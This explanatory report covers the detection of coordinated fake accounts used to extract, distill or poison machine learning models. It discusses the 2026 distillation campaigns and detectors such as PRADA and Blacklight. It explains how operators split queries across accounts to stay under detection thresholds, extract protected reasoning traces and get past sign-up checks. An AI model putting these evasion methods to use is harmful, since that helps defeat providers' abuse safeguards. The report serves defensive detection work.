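# Detecting coordinated fake accounts that abuse machine learning services: graph, IP and timing methods

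## What is a Sybil attack on a machine learning service?

In a Sybil attack on a computer system, one actor poses as many independent users. This defeats rules that treat each account as a separate person, such as limits on requests per user, free trials for new customers, votes and bans. Machine learning services, which let outsiders send inputs to a trained model over the internet and receive its answers, depend on many such rules. A company that wants to copy a model can divide its questions among thousands of accounts, so that no account sends an unusual number. Accounts that look independent but are run by one actor are called Sybil accounts. When one actor uses many accounts towards one goal, the effort is called a campaign and the accounts are called colluding accounts.

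In a Sybil attack, an attacker forges multiple identities on a network. The Microsoft researcher John Douceur named it in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, after the book *Sybil*, a case study of a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder.

### Douceur's result

Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which computers with no common owner store files or run calculations for one another. These systems rely on redundancy. If a user stores copies of a file with five strangers, the file survives if one of them cheats, but the copies give no protection if all five strangers are the same machine. Douceur therefore distinguished an entity (the machine or person) from an identity (the name it uses), and asked how a participant who sees only messages could tell whether two identities belong to two entities.

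His model makes assumptions that favor the defender: every message arrives within a bounded time, nobody can jam the network, and cryptography works. Even so, a key can prove only that the same party has come back, not that another key belongs to someone else. Without a trusted authority, the only direct proof that two identities are separate entities is for them to do something together that a single entity could not do alone.

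A computational puzzle is one such test. The challenger sends a random number *y* and asks for two values, *x* and *z*. When *x*, *y* and *z* are joined in that order and put through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, the result must end in *n* zero bits. Finding a solution takes a number of attempts proportional to 2ⁿ⁻¹, but checking one takes a single step. If two identities each solve a different puzzle within the time limit, they are probably using two computers.

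Douceur proved four short lemmas on how far this can go.

1. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can present ρ identities. A server a hundred times faster than the slowest honest laptop solves a hundred puzzles in the time allowed for one.
2. If the challenger does not test all identities simultaneously, the number has no limit, because the attacker can pass one test and reuse the same computer for the next.
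3. If a system admits anyone for whom *q* existing members vouch, an attacker who gets *q* identities in can vouch for as many more as it likes.
4. If the honest members do not coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can satisfy one group of *q* members after another. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, it can gain 100 identities.

A system without an authority can keep Sybil identities out only if participants have nearly identical resources, everyone tests every identity at the same time, and more identities vouch for each newcomer than there are faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur held that no large system can assume or create these conditions.

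The result shows that a system cannot be sure of rejecting false identities when they try to join. It does not settle whether the system can detect them later from their behaviour.

### Why a sign-up page does not solve the problem

The provider of a commercial machine learning service is a central authority that issues every account. But Douceur's argument requires an authority that vouches for a one-to-one match between entities and identities, and a provider that issues accounts against an email address doesn't do this. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but Douceur gave no method of ensuring that each entity receives just one certificate. In practice, this requires a manual or in-person check, which is expensive at scale, and the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen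 identities.

Providers mostly rely instead on identifiers that other organizations issue, such as phone numbers from telephone companies, payment cards from banks, and internet addresses from the bodies that allocate them. Douceur called this implicit certification and warned that an unrelated change in how those identifiers work can undermine it. His example was a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses that would have weakened a storage system that identified its members by address.

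Phone verification can offer little protection against fake accounts. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* describes a phone check before a user creates a first API key (the credential a program uses to send requests on behalf of an account), but none for opening a ChatGPT account. Vendors sell phone verifications in bulk. In the year to July 2025, the average price of one text-message verification was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. At the American price, 24,000 verifications would cost about $6,200. The actual cost would be higher because some purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. The prices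 are also averages across many kinds of platform, and verifications for an AI provider with stricter checks may cost more. Even so, the cost is small compared with the value of what an account can extract.

### What attackers do with many accounts

Three kinds of service are vulnerable to Sybil attacks. Prediction APIs let a customer's program send an input, such as a photograph or a row of figures, and receive a model's prediction, usually for a fee per request. Chat products let people send inputs and receive responses themselves, often with a free allowance. The third kind is systems that train on data from their users, such as ratings and corrections.

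Copying a model through its answers, or model extraction, is the best studied of the attacker's aims. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little it can take. One of their targets was logistic regression, a model that multiplies each of *d* input numbers by a weight, adds a constant β, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

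Here *x* is the list of inputs and *w* the list of weights. Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, so every answer that includes the probability supplies one linear equation, and *d* + 1 answers are normally enough to solve for all the weights and the constant β. The researchers trained a related model on images of digits through Amazon's service and then attacked it as an outsider would. With 650 queries, they obtained in 70 seconds a copy that agreed with the original on every input tested. Seven years later, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* that commercial services could still be copied, though their copies matched the originals less closely. They trained imitations of services that recognise facial expressions. On one set of faces, the imitation of Amazon's service gave the same label as the original for 64% of images, and the imitation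 of Microsoft's did so for 84%.

An attack of 650 queries hardly needs a second account, but someone copying a large language model has to collect answers in bulk and train another model on them. This is distillation, an ordinary technique that becomes a form of extraction when the owner of the first model has not permitted it. In the largest case in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three campaigns together made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, a volume that many honest customers exceed. Researchers have begun to include splitting queries across accounts in their tests. *FlowGuard* (2026), a study of attacks on intrusion detectors for energy systems, has a "Sybil setting" in which one fixed budget of queries is spread over 100 client identities.

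Attackers can also probe a model to find inputs it handles wrongly. Tramèr and colleagues noted that someone who has extracted a spam filter can use that knowledge to evade it. With enough accounts, a spammer might skip extraction and send a hundred variants of one message, each from a different account, to see which get through. No single account would then accumulate a suspicious run of rejections.

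Poisoning means corrupting a model through the data, feedback or updates it learns from. It is closest to the attack Douceur had in mind, because the number of identities itself affects the result. If a provider retrains a chatbot on users' ratings, for example, five hundred fake accounts that all approve answers recommending one brand of medicine would count as five hundred satisfied people.

Attackers can also make money from having many accounts. A new account at an AI company often comes with free computing, which thieves use up or resell, as Roberts (2026) reported in *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft*. Stripe, a payments company that sells a product to block this abuse, has published figures on it. Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, counted more than 550,000 high-risk free trials blocked at four AI businesses in two months, and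 estimated that this avoided $4.4 million in computing costs. That is about $8 per trial, some thirty times the average American price of a phone verification. It is less clear how common the abuse is. Bakouch, in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, linked more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to multi-account abuse, whereas a Stripe speaker in Every's *How Stripe is building for an agent native world* put the share at about 7%. Being "linked to" abuse may be a looser test than being an abuser, but neither figure comes with a definition that would confirm this. Either share can be ruinous for a small firm. Vo (2026), in *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, described losing tens of thousands of dollars to such schemes over a year and ending free trials altogether.

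Spare accounts also help their owner keep operating despite bans. In the networks Anthropic described, a new account replaced each one the company banned. Some of these networks are relays, which forward other people's requests to a model through their own pool of accounts. A single relay account may carry both a copier's requests and those of customers who only want to chat.

### What a provider can see

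A provider cannot observe who sits behind an account. It has five kinds of indirect evidence:

- Registration and payment data may reveal a common buyer, when the same card, device or disposable email domain turns up behind accounts with different names.
- Network addresses may reveal shared machines or a shared proxy, when supposedly unrelated accounts connect from the same place.
- Request times may reveal a dispatcher, the client software that decides which account sends the next request, when accounts start, pause and resume together.
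- Query content may reveal a common task, when many accounts send variations of one prompt or work through the same narrow subject.
- Ties between accounts, such as friendships or invitations, may reveal a cluster of fakes that has many links within itself and few to established users.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) advises providers to compare usage with the subscription that pays for it, and to watch for new accounts that run at maximum usage from the start.

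All of this evidence has innocent explanations. Students share a campus network and a homework deadline, and a firm may pay for fifty employees with one card. This report calls such similarity among unrelated or legitimate accounts "benign coordination". Single requests seldom help to distinguish it from an attack. Extraction queries are plausible individually, according to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), and the suspicious signal may build up only over many requests.

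### How to judge a detector

Software usually compares the content of queries by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If one algebra question becomes (0.9, 0.1), another becomes (0.8, 0.2) and a request for a birthday poem becomes (0.1, 0.9), the algebra questions are 0.14 apart and the poem request is 1.13 from the first algebra question.

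Suppose a detector uses such distances to score 14 accounts from 0 to 100 by how closely their queries resemble those of other accounts. Four accounts are colluding and score 95, 80, 40 and 30. Ten are innocent and score 60, 35, 25, 20, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5 and 5. The provider chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every account that scores at or above it. Three measures describe the outcome. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are colluding. Recall is the share of colluding accounts that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags.

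| Threshold | Accounts flagged | Colluding among them | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 50 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 50% | 10% |
| 30 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 100% | 20% |

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the scores rank accounts without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen colluding account scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 10 = 40 such pairs, and the colluding account scores higher in 37 of them, so the AUC is 37/40, or about 0.93. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

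High marks on one measure can go with poor marks on another. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, planted 50 simulated colluding accounts among real chat users and looked for them by query content alone. When the main detector raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it named were colluding, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the colluders. That is good enough to start an investigation and far too little to shut a campaign down. (Precision also depends on how common colluders are, and they were far more common in these tests than on a large service.)

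AUC can also mislead, because it averages over every threshold, including those with more false alarms than any provider would accept. In Khilar's comparison, a test that looked for a shift in the whole week's traffic had a higher AUC than the main detector, 0.97 against 0.88. But when thresholds were set in hindsight to give both a 1% false alarm rate, that test caught 70% of campaigns built from one set of mathematics questions, while the main detector caught 80%.

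What a false-alarm rate counts matters as much as the rate itself. Khilar's rates count stretches of traffic without a campaign, while the example above counts innocent accounts. In one run, the detector raised no false alarms in 960 samples of traffic, but the samples came from only 24 separate weeks, and samples from the same week are not independent. With 24 independent observations, zero false alarms is compatible with a true rate as high as about 12%. If all 960 samples were independent, that upper limit would be about 0.3%.

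## Which coordinated campaigns have been documented, and how solid is the evidence?

In 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each described campaigns to copy their models, and three US government agencies issued a joint advisory on such campaigns. Most of the companies they named are Chinese AI developers. These disclosures are the best public record of how colluding accounts behave on a commercial service. However, they come from interested parties, who have released little evidence that outsiders can check.

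### What the providers reported

Google published first, on February 12. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes over 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning traces of Gemini models. A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes out before it answers. Providers usually show only a summary, and a competitor can use the full text to train its own model. The attackers told Gemini to reason in the user's language, and the range of questions suggested to Google that they wanted to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Google did not say how many accounts were involved, when the prompts were sent or who sent them, so this case documents extraction but not necessarily a Sybil attack.

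Eleven days later, Anthropic named three Chinese companies. Of the 16 million exchanges (requests with their answers) it had counted, it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax's requests mostly concerned coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which gave DeepSeek a scoring system for training its own model.

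Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September and covered seven Chinese companies. In the largest campaign, Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then trained its Qwen models on the transcripts. Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users, and Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude. Real people had written many of the queries in these three cases, so the queries would have looked more natural than ones generated by a script.

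One company, which Anthropic did not name, sent over 12,000 requests as a trial, each using a different trick to obtain Claude's reasoning. Most of the tricks failed, and the company built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reports that the company observed 16,000 prompts with a similar extraction pattern from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

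For five campaigns, the disclosures include requests, accounts and days, which is enough to work out an average rate.

| Campaign | Target | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Claude | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Alibaba, May to July | Claude | over 151 million | 3,500 (busiest day) | 92 | about 470 |
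| Zhipu, one pipeline, June | Claude | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | Claude | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Claude | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| Several operators, some linked to Moonshot, July | OpenAI's models | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

The average account in Alibaba's campaign sent over 400 times as many requests on its busiest day as the average account in OpenAI's case. A limit of 100 requests a day would have stopped typical accounts of Alibaba and Zhipu (a developer that operates abroad as Z.ai), but not the other three campaigns.

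These rates are rough, and some depend on which part of a campaign the provider chose to describe. The 470 for Alibaba was calculated from a three-month total and the number of accounts on one day. Zhipu's row covers a single pipeline, but Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days. If all of them went through the same 273 accounts, the rate was about 1,100. Moonshot's row covers one episode of about 30,000 requests a day, but Anthropic attributed over 23 million to Moonshot from May to July, or about 250,000 a day. OpenAI counted only the prompts that fitted the pattern, not anything else those users sent. Bans also distort the averages. If each of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts lasted only two of the ten days, it sent about 28 requests on each of those days.

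Operators can choose how much traffic each account sends, so volume per account does not define a campaign. In the campaign Anthropic described in February, Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, which is at least 3,400 each. In the later relay episode, it averaged 56 per account over ten days. High volume does not reveal a campaign's purpose either. Anthropic also traced about 2.36 million messages sent over two weeks to a Chinese studio that ran fake personas on dating apps and used Claude to talk to its victims. The studio reached Claude through resellers and throwaway accounts, as the copiers did, and sent almost six times as many messages as Xiaomi's whole campaign.

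### The market for access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Relays, known in the trade as "transfer stations", supply these customers instead. According to Anthropic, the relays open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Banning an account whose key was stolen would punish the victim.

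Much of the software these campaigns need is free. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a China-linked hacking group tried to use a publicly available script for registering premium AI accounts in bulk. The script reportedly gets past the CAPTCHA and text-message checks, confirms that the account works and immediately cancels the subscription. Other programs, such as Claude Relay Service, put many accounts behind a single address and choose which account handles each customer request. Companies can use such gateways legitimately to manage their own keys, so the software does not by itself prove abuse.

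Relay operators treat accounts as disposable. Just Security reported that replacements for the accounts Anthropic banned in the February campaigns appeared within hours. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used residential proxies (services that route traffic through home connections), disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. After Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool it had in reserve.

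The September advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI describes the same practice at a larger scale. When a provider blocks one route to a model, software automatically switches to another, such as a cloud company that also offers the model or an aggregator that hides information about the user. The agencies also found that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. A provider that looks only at its own sign-ups may therefore see a fraction of a campaign.

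Relays also mix their customers' traffic, and one network that Anthropic described did so across more than 20,000 accounts at once. While investigating biological misuse, Anthropic found an account that someone had opened with a randomly generated email address and run through proxies shared with a banned account farm. More than a dozen unrelated customers were using the account, and they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them drafted a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Many entities shared one identity, the reverse of Douceur's problem, so there may be no single answer to whether such an account is colluding.

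Some copiers do not need their own accounts, because relay operators often save their customers' exchanges and sell them. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts collected by intermediaries. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company to harvest exchanges for itself. Anthropic inferred this purpose from the relay's catalogue, which offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because customers pay such relays for access to American models.

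### Who was behind the accounts?

The providers claim that the accounts were coordinated, that their operators wanted training data, and that a particular company was responsible. The public evidence is strongest for coordination and weakest for the company's responsibility.

In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic cited shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and synchronized traffic, which suggested that a dispatcher was spreading the load. More generally, it described variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Innocent customers might produce one of these patterns by chance, but the combination would be hard to explain without a common operator. Alibaba's move from one pool to another after a ban is also hard to explain without one.

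The evidence of purpose is fairly good too, since some requests have few uses other than training a model. Zhipu, for example, fed captured reasoning traces back to Claude to clean them up for training. But the totals include more than stolen training examples. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days were used to clean material that Zhipu already had, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its training systems.

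Responsibility is harder to establish because a relay stands between the provider and the customer. A shared card or network address may identify only the relay. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts it had linked to Alibaba. To identify the customer, a provider needs clues in the requests or in their metadata, the technical details sent with them. In February, Anthropic said it had used metadata to trace requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek and had matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. It also noted that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. The quick move suggests that the operator was attentive but does little to identify it, since many ordinary customers also switch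 when a new model comes out.

Anthropic wrote that it had "high confidence" in these attributions, and the level of detail makes them credible. In September, for example, it reported that Zhipu's employees had switched from one Claude model to another because they thought the older one had weaker safeguards. Anthropic probably learned this from the content of their requests. But it published none of the underlying records, so readers cannot verify the attributions themselves. For the dating-app operation, the same document lists web domains, a network address and app package names that other investigators can look up, but it has no such list for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic may have good reasons for withholding this evidence, since publishing it would help operators avoid detection and the requests contained private data.

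OpenAI, which disclosed less, attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. It was unsure whether the rest was related, so the 4,000 users in the table may belong to several campaigns. Johnson noted that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution, and the company declined to provide any "for security reasons".

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe attackers using the same trick to extract a model's reasoning. Both companies return this reasoning to the customer in a protected form so that the model can refer to it later in the conversation. The attackers copied the protected material into a new conversation and asked the model to write it out in plain text. Anthropic attributed the trick to Moonshot and DeepSeek, and OpenAI found it in the campaign it partly attributed to Moonshot. The two accounts support each other, but less strongly than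 independent findings would, because AI companies share information about attackers and one attribution may have influenced the other. The trick is also not unique to Moonshot, since outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August.

The government advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun. All but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's disclosures. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" (a token is a word or part of a word) since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. It is unclear how much the agencies relied on the AI companies' own data, so the advisory may not be independent confirmation.

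Some of the advisory's details are also wrong or badly explained. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after mid-2025, and the advisory dates R1's release to early 2025. The models that Moonshot supposedly exploited include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so using it required no fake accounts or breach of access controls. These mistakes do not refute the main charge, but they suggest that the agencies compiled the lists without much checking.

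### Two totals for Alibaba

The number of exchanges in a campaign is also uncertain, even when a single provider counts them. In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* (2026). In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July and did not mention the earlier figure.

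The two periods overlap, so the simplest explanation is that the campaign grew after the June count, but this works only if the count ended before the article appeared on June 25. Even if the larger total includes all of the earlier 28.8 million exchanges, about 122 million remain. If the count ran until June 25, those 122 million had to fit into the last 36 days of the later period, at 3.4 million a day, which exceeds the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reported. If the count stopped on June 5, the campaign had to average 2.2 million a day, about three-quarters of its peak, for the remaining 56 days.

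It seems more likely that Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed in June or had not yet traced to Alibaba. The second pool of accounts makes this plausible. If so, the June figure greatly undercounted a campaign that Anthropic was already investigating, and other totals published soon after discovery may also be too low.

### Interests and omissions

The providers have reasons to present these campaigns as large and damaging. They compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, a policy it has long supported. Anthropic argues that distillation makes Chinese laboratories look more inventive than they are, and that people mistake this for proof that the restrictions have failed. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) described Google's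 report as a self-assessment that cast the company as "the victim and the hero". It also called Google's view of extraction as intellectual property theft "a somewhat loaded position".

This criticism concerns the framing more than the facts. Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world rather than China in particular, while a White House memo from April 2026, quoted by Lawfare, blamed foreign entities "principally based in China". Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

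The larger problem for anyone building a detector is that Anthropic has not reported how many innocent accounts it banned in these operations, so nobody outside the company can calculate the precision or false-alarm rate of its methods. The published cases also probably overrepresent careless operators, because they include only the ones that providers caught. For example, Moonshot's requests carried metadata that pointed to its senior staff. SenseTime bought its transcripts from others but used Claude to write the software that processed them, which may be how Anthropic found out.

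## Why does watching one account at a time fail?

Most detectors built between 2018 and 2021 keep a separate record for each account and raise an alarm when one record holds enough evidence. An operator who spreads a campaign across enough accounts avoids the alarm because no single record reaches that threshold. The early detectors also rely on an attacker's queries resembling one another in ways that a customer's do not. This resemblance was common in attacks on image classifiers, which the detectors were designed to catch, but is much less common in attacks on language models.

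### Detectors with a separate memory for each account

*PRADA* (2018) introduced a detector of the same name that looks for unnatural spacing between queries. The distances between customers' images roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Many extraction attacks of the time began with a few real images and made thousands more by altering them in fixed steps, so the same distances kept recurring. For each account, PRADA works as follows:

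1. When an image arrives, the model assigns it to a class, such as the digit 7. PRADA measures the distance to the closest image of that class it has kept from the same account, and adds this distance to a list.
2. It keeps the new image for later comparisons only if the image is not too close to those it already has.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA drops the extreme values and calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes.
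4. If the statistic falls below a threshold, PRADA raises an alarm.

PRADA caught two attacks on a model that reads handwritten digits, after 120 and 130 queries, soon after each attack switched from real images to artificial ones, and it raised no false alarms. Detection was harder on traffic signs, where the threshold that caught every attack also produced many false alarms on photographs taken from a car approaching a sign, because successive photographs were nearly alike.

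SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, instead counts the pairs of similar queries within an account and flags the account if there are too many. It relies on an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into an embedding. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), the encoder's training included images altered to fool it (adversarial training). In its original tests, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of innocent accounts.

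*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector for a different attack, the search for adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that make a model misclassify it, such as a photograph that still looks like a dog but is labeled a truck. An attacker who cannot see inside the model can find one by altering an image slightly, checking the model's answer and repeating this thousands of times. The detector stores embeddings of each account's past queries, finds the 50 closest to each new query and averages their distances from it. If the average is too small, the provider bans the account and clears its history.

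One attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, or one every 51 queries. Another needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms, also one every 51. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so the 51st is the first it can flag. It caught both attacks almost as early as it could, and both still succeeded. An operator who retired each account after 50 queries would need 295 accounts for the first attack instead of 288, and would never set off an alarm.

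Chen and colleagues recognised that attackers could open new accounts, and measured an attack by how many accounts it used up. Their best attack disguised its queries with a neural network and set off 97 alarms, each of which would use up an account. They estimated that running it through a single account, with enough filler queries to avoid every alarm, would cost about $1,500. But 97 phone verifications at the average American price of $0.26 would cost about $25, and the queries themselves about $20. The single account would be cheaper only if new accounts cost more than about $15 each.

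### The arithmetic of splitting

Suppose a detector gives every query a suspicion score. Innocent queries average 0, extraction queries average 0.1, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. One score reveals almost nothing. Over *n* extraction queries, however, the total rises by 0.1*n* on average, while its random variation grows only as √*n*. Measured in standard deviations, the evidence is

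z = 0.1*n* / √*n* = 0.1√*n*

If the alarm is set at z = 4, an account reaches it after 1,600 queries. A campaign of 160,000 queries could divide them in several ways:

| Accounts | Queries per account | Average z per account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160,000 | 40 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 4 |
| 200 | 800 | 2.8 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 1 |

With more than 100 accounts, the average account's score stays below the alarm threshold. Real scores vary around these averages, so by chance about 24 of the 200 accounts would still cross it, but only about 2 of the 1,600.

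Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. An alarm at z = 2 would flag the average colluding account after 400 queries, so the operator would need more than 400 accounts instead of more than 100. The 300 additional phone verifications would cost about $78. Meanwhile, the share of innocent accounts flagged by chance would rise from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 44, or from about 32 accounts to 23,000 on a service with a million accounts.

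*PRADA* acknowledges that an attacker with enough clients could escape detection by splitting queries among them. The attacker could instead add dummy queries to restore the bell curve, but that takes roughly three to ten dummies for every useful query, whereas splitting takes none. In the paper's experiments, 102,400 queries produced a close copy of the digit model. Splitting them among 1,024 accounts leaves 100 each, too few for PRADA to run its test.

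In Khilar's tests, the 50 simulated colluding accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each. Monitors that judged accounts separately detected the campaign in at most 1% of weeks. (Khilar counted a detection only if the alarm disappeared when the campaign was removed.)

Watching individual accounts can still catch operators who are careless or in a hurry. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 860 requests on their busiest day, a rate that would trigger the alarm in this example within two days. Splitting queries across accounts also leaves the evidence intact. If the provider in the example knew which accounts belonged together, it could pool their 160,000 queries and get a z of 40, ten times the alarm level.

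### A memory shared by all accounts

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, built a detector that pools queries without knowing who sent them. Like Chen and colleagues, they wanted to stop attackers from crafting adversarial examples, but they assumed from the start that the attacker had many accounts and network addresses. Blacklight reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear.
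2. It slides a window 20 values wide along the image, one value at a time, and puts the contents through a hash function at each position. A small color photograph yields 3,053 hashes. A secret random number goes into each hash, so an attacker cannot predict the result.
3. It sorts the hashes numerically and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint. A slightly altered image usually keeps most of the same 50.
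4. It compares the fingerprint with those of all stored queries, from every account. If more than 25 hashes match those of an earlier image, it rejects the query.

Switching accounts doesn't help an attacker evade Blacklight, because it compares queries regardless of which account sent them. If one account sends an image and another sends a slightly altered copy, the second query matches the first, even if it is the only query the second account ever sends. Blacklight blocks the matching query itself and doesn't rely on banning accounts, so the attacker learns nothing from that query and gains nothing by moving to a new account.

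Li and colleagues compared Blacklight with stateful detection on the same set of small photographs. Blacklight flagged 69% of the queries in the attack it handled worst and over 96% in the other four, while stateful detection flagged less than 2% in all five. Much of this gap arises because stateful detection clears an account's history after each alarm, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or just under 2%. Still, between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded against stateful detection, while none succeeded against Blacklight within 100,000 queries. Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images.

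The store takes up about 2 gigabytes per million queries, and the provider empties it every day or two to save space. An attacker could stop after each rejection and wait for the next reset, but with daily resets even the fastest attack would take about three years.

Attackers have since adapted. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) lists several attacks designed to evade such detectors, although one of them, OARS, defeated that paper's own detector only by adding a lot of visible noise. False alarms also limit how strict a detector can be. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate such systems can achieve for a given false-alarm rate. A memory shared across customers adds more false alarms, because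 two customers who upload the same popular picture will match.

Blacklight's larger weakness against extraction is that it looks for near-identical queries. An attacker crafting an adversarial example has to keep submitting almost the same image, but someone copying a language model can vary their queries, and will usually learn more from 100,000 different mathematics problems than from 100,000 versions of one.

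### How the old detectors fared on language models

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (June 2026), Liu, Guo and Dong first tested PRADA and SEAT on text queries using each detector's original way of scoring accounts. PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of innocent users, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of innocent users. Both detectors failed even though these attackers had not split their queries or mixed in innocent ones.

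One reason is that text queries used for model extraction are not always more similar to each other than ordinary queries are. When the researchers adapted SEAT to text and let it raise an alarm for unusually few similar pairs as well as unusually many, its average detection rate rose from 34% to 78% and its false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 13%.

Earlier tests on images had shown signs of this problem. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that PRADA caught at least 97% of attacks that altered images in steps, given 500 queries, but no more than 39% of those that used ordinary photographs or images from a generator. *D-ADD* (2025) reported the same weakness against attackers who use natural photographs from another dataset.

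### Testing a window of traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong proposed testing a whole window of traffic, which may come from one account or thousands. Their method asks whether the mixture of queries in the window differs from the provider's usual mixture. It measures the difference with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within normal traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

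Similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the window is ordinary traffic, all three averages are about equal, say 0.4, and the result is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. If the window concentrates on unusual subjects, its queries might average 0.5 in similarity to one another but only 0.3 to normal traffic, and the result is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.3.

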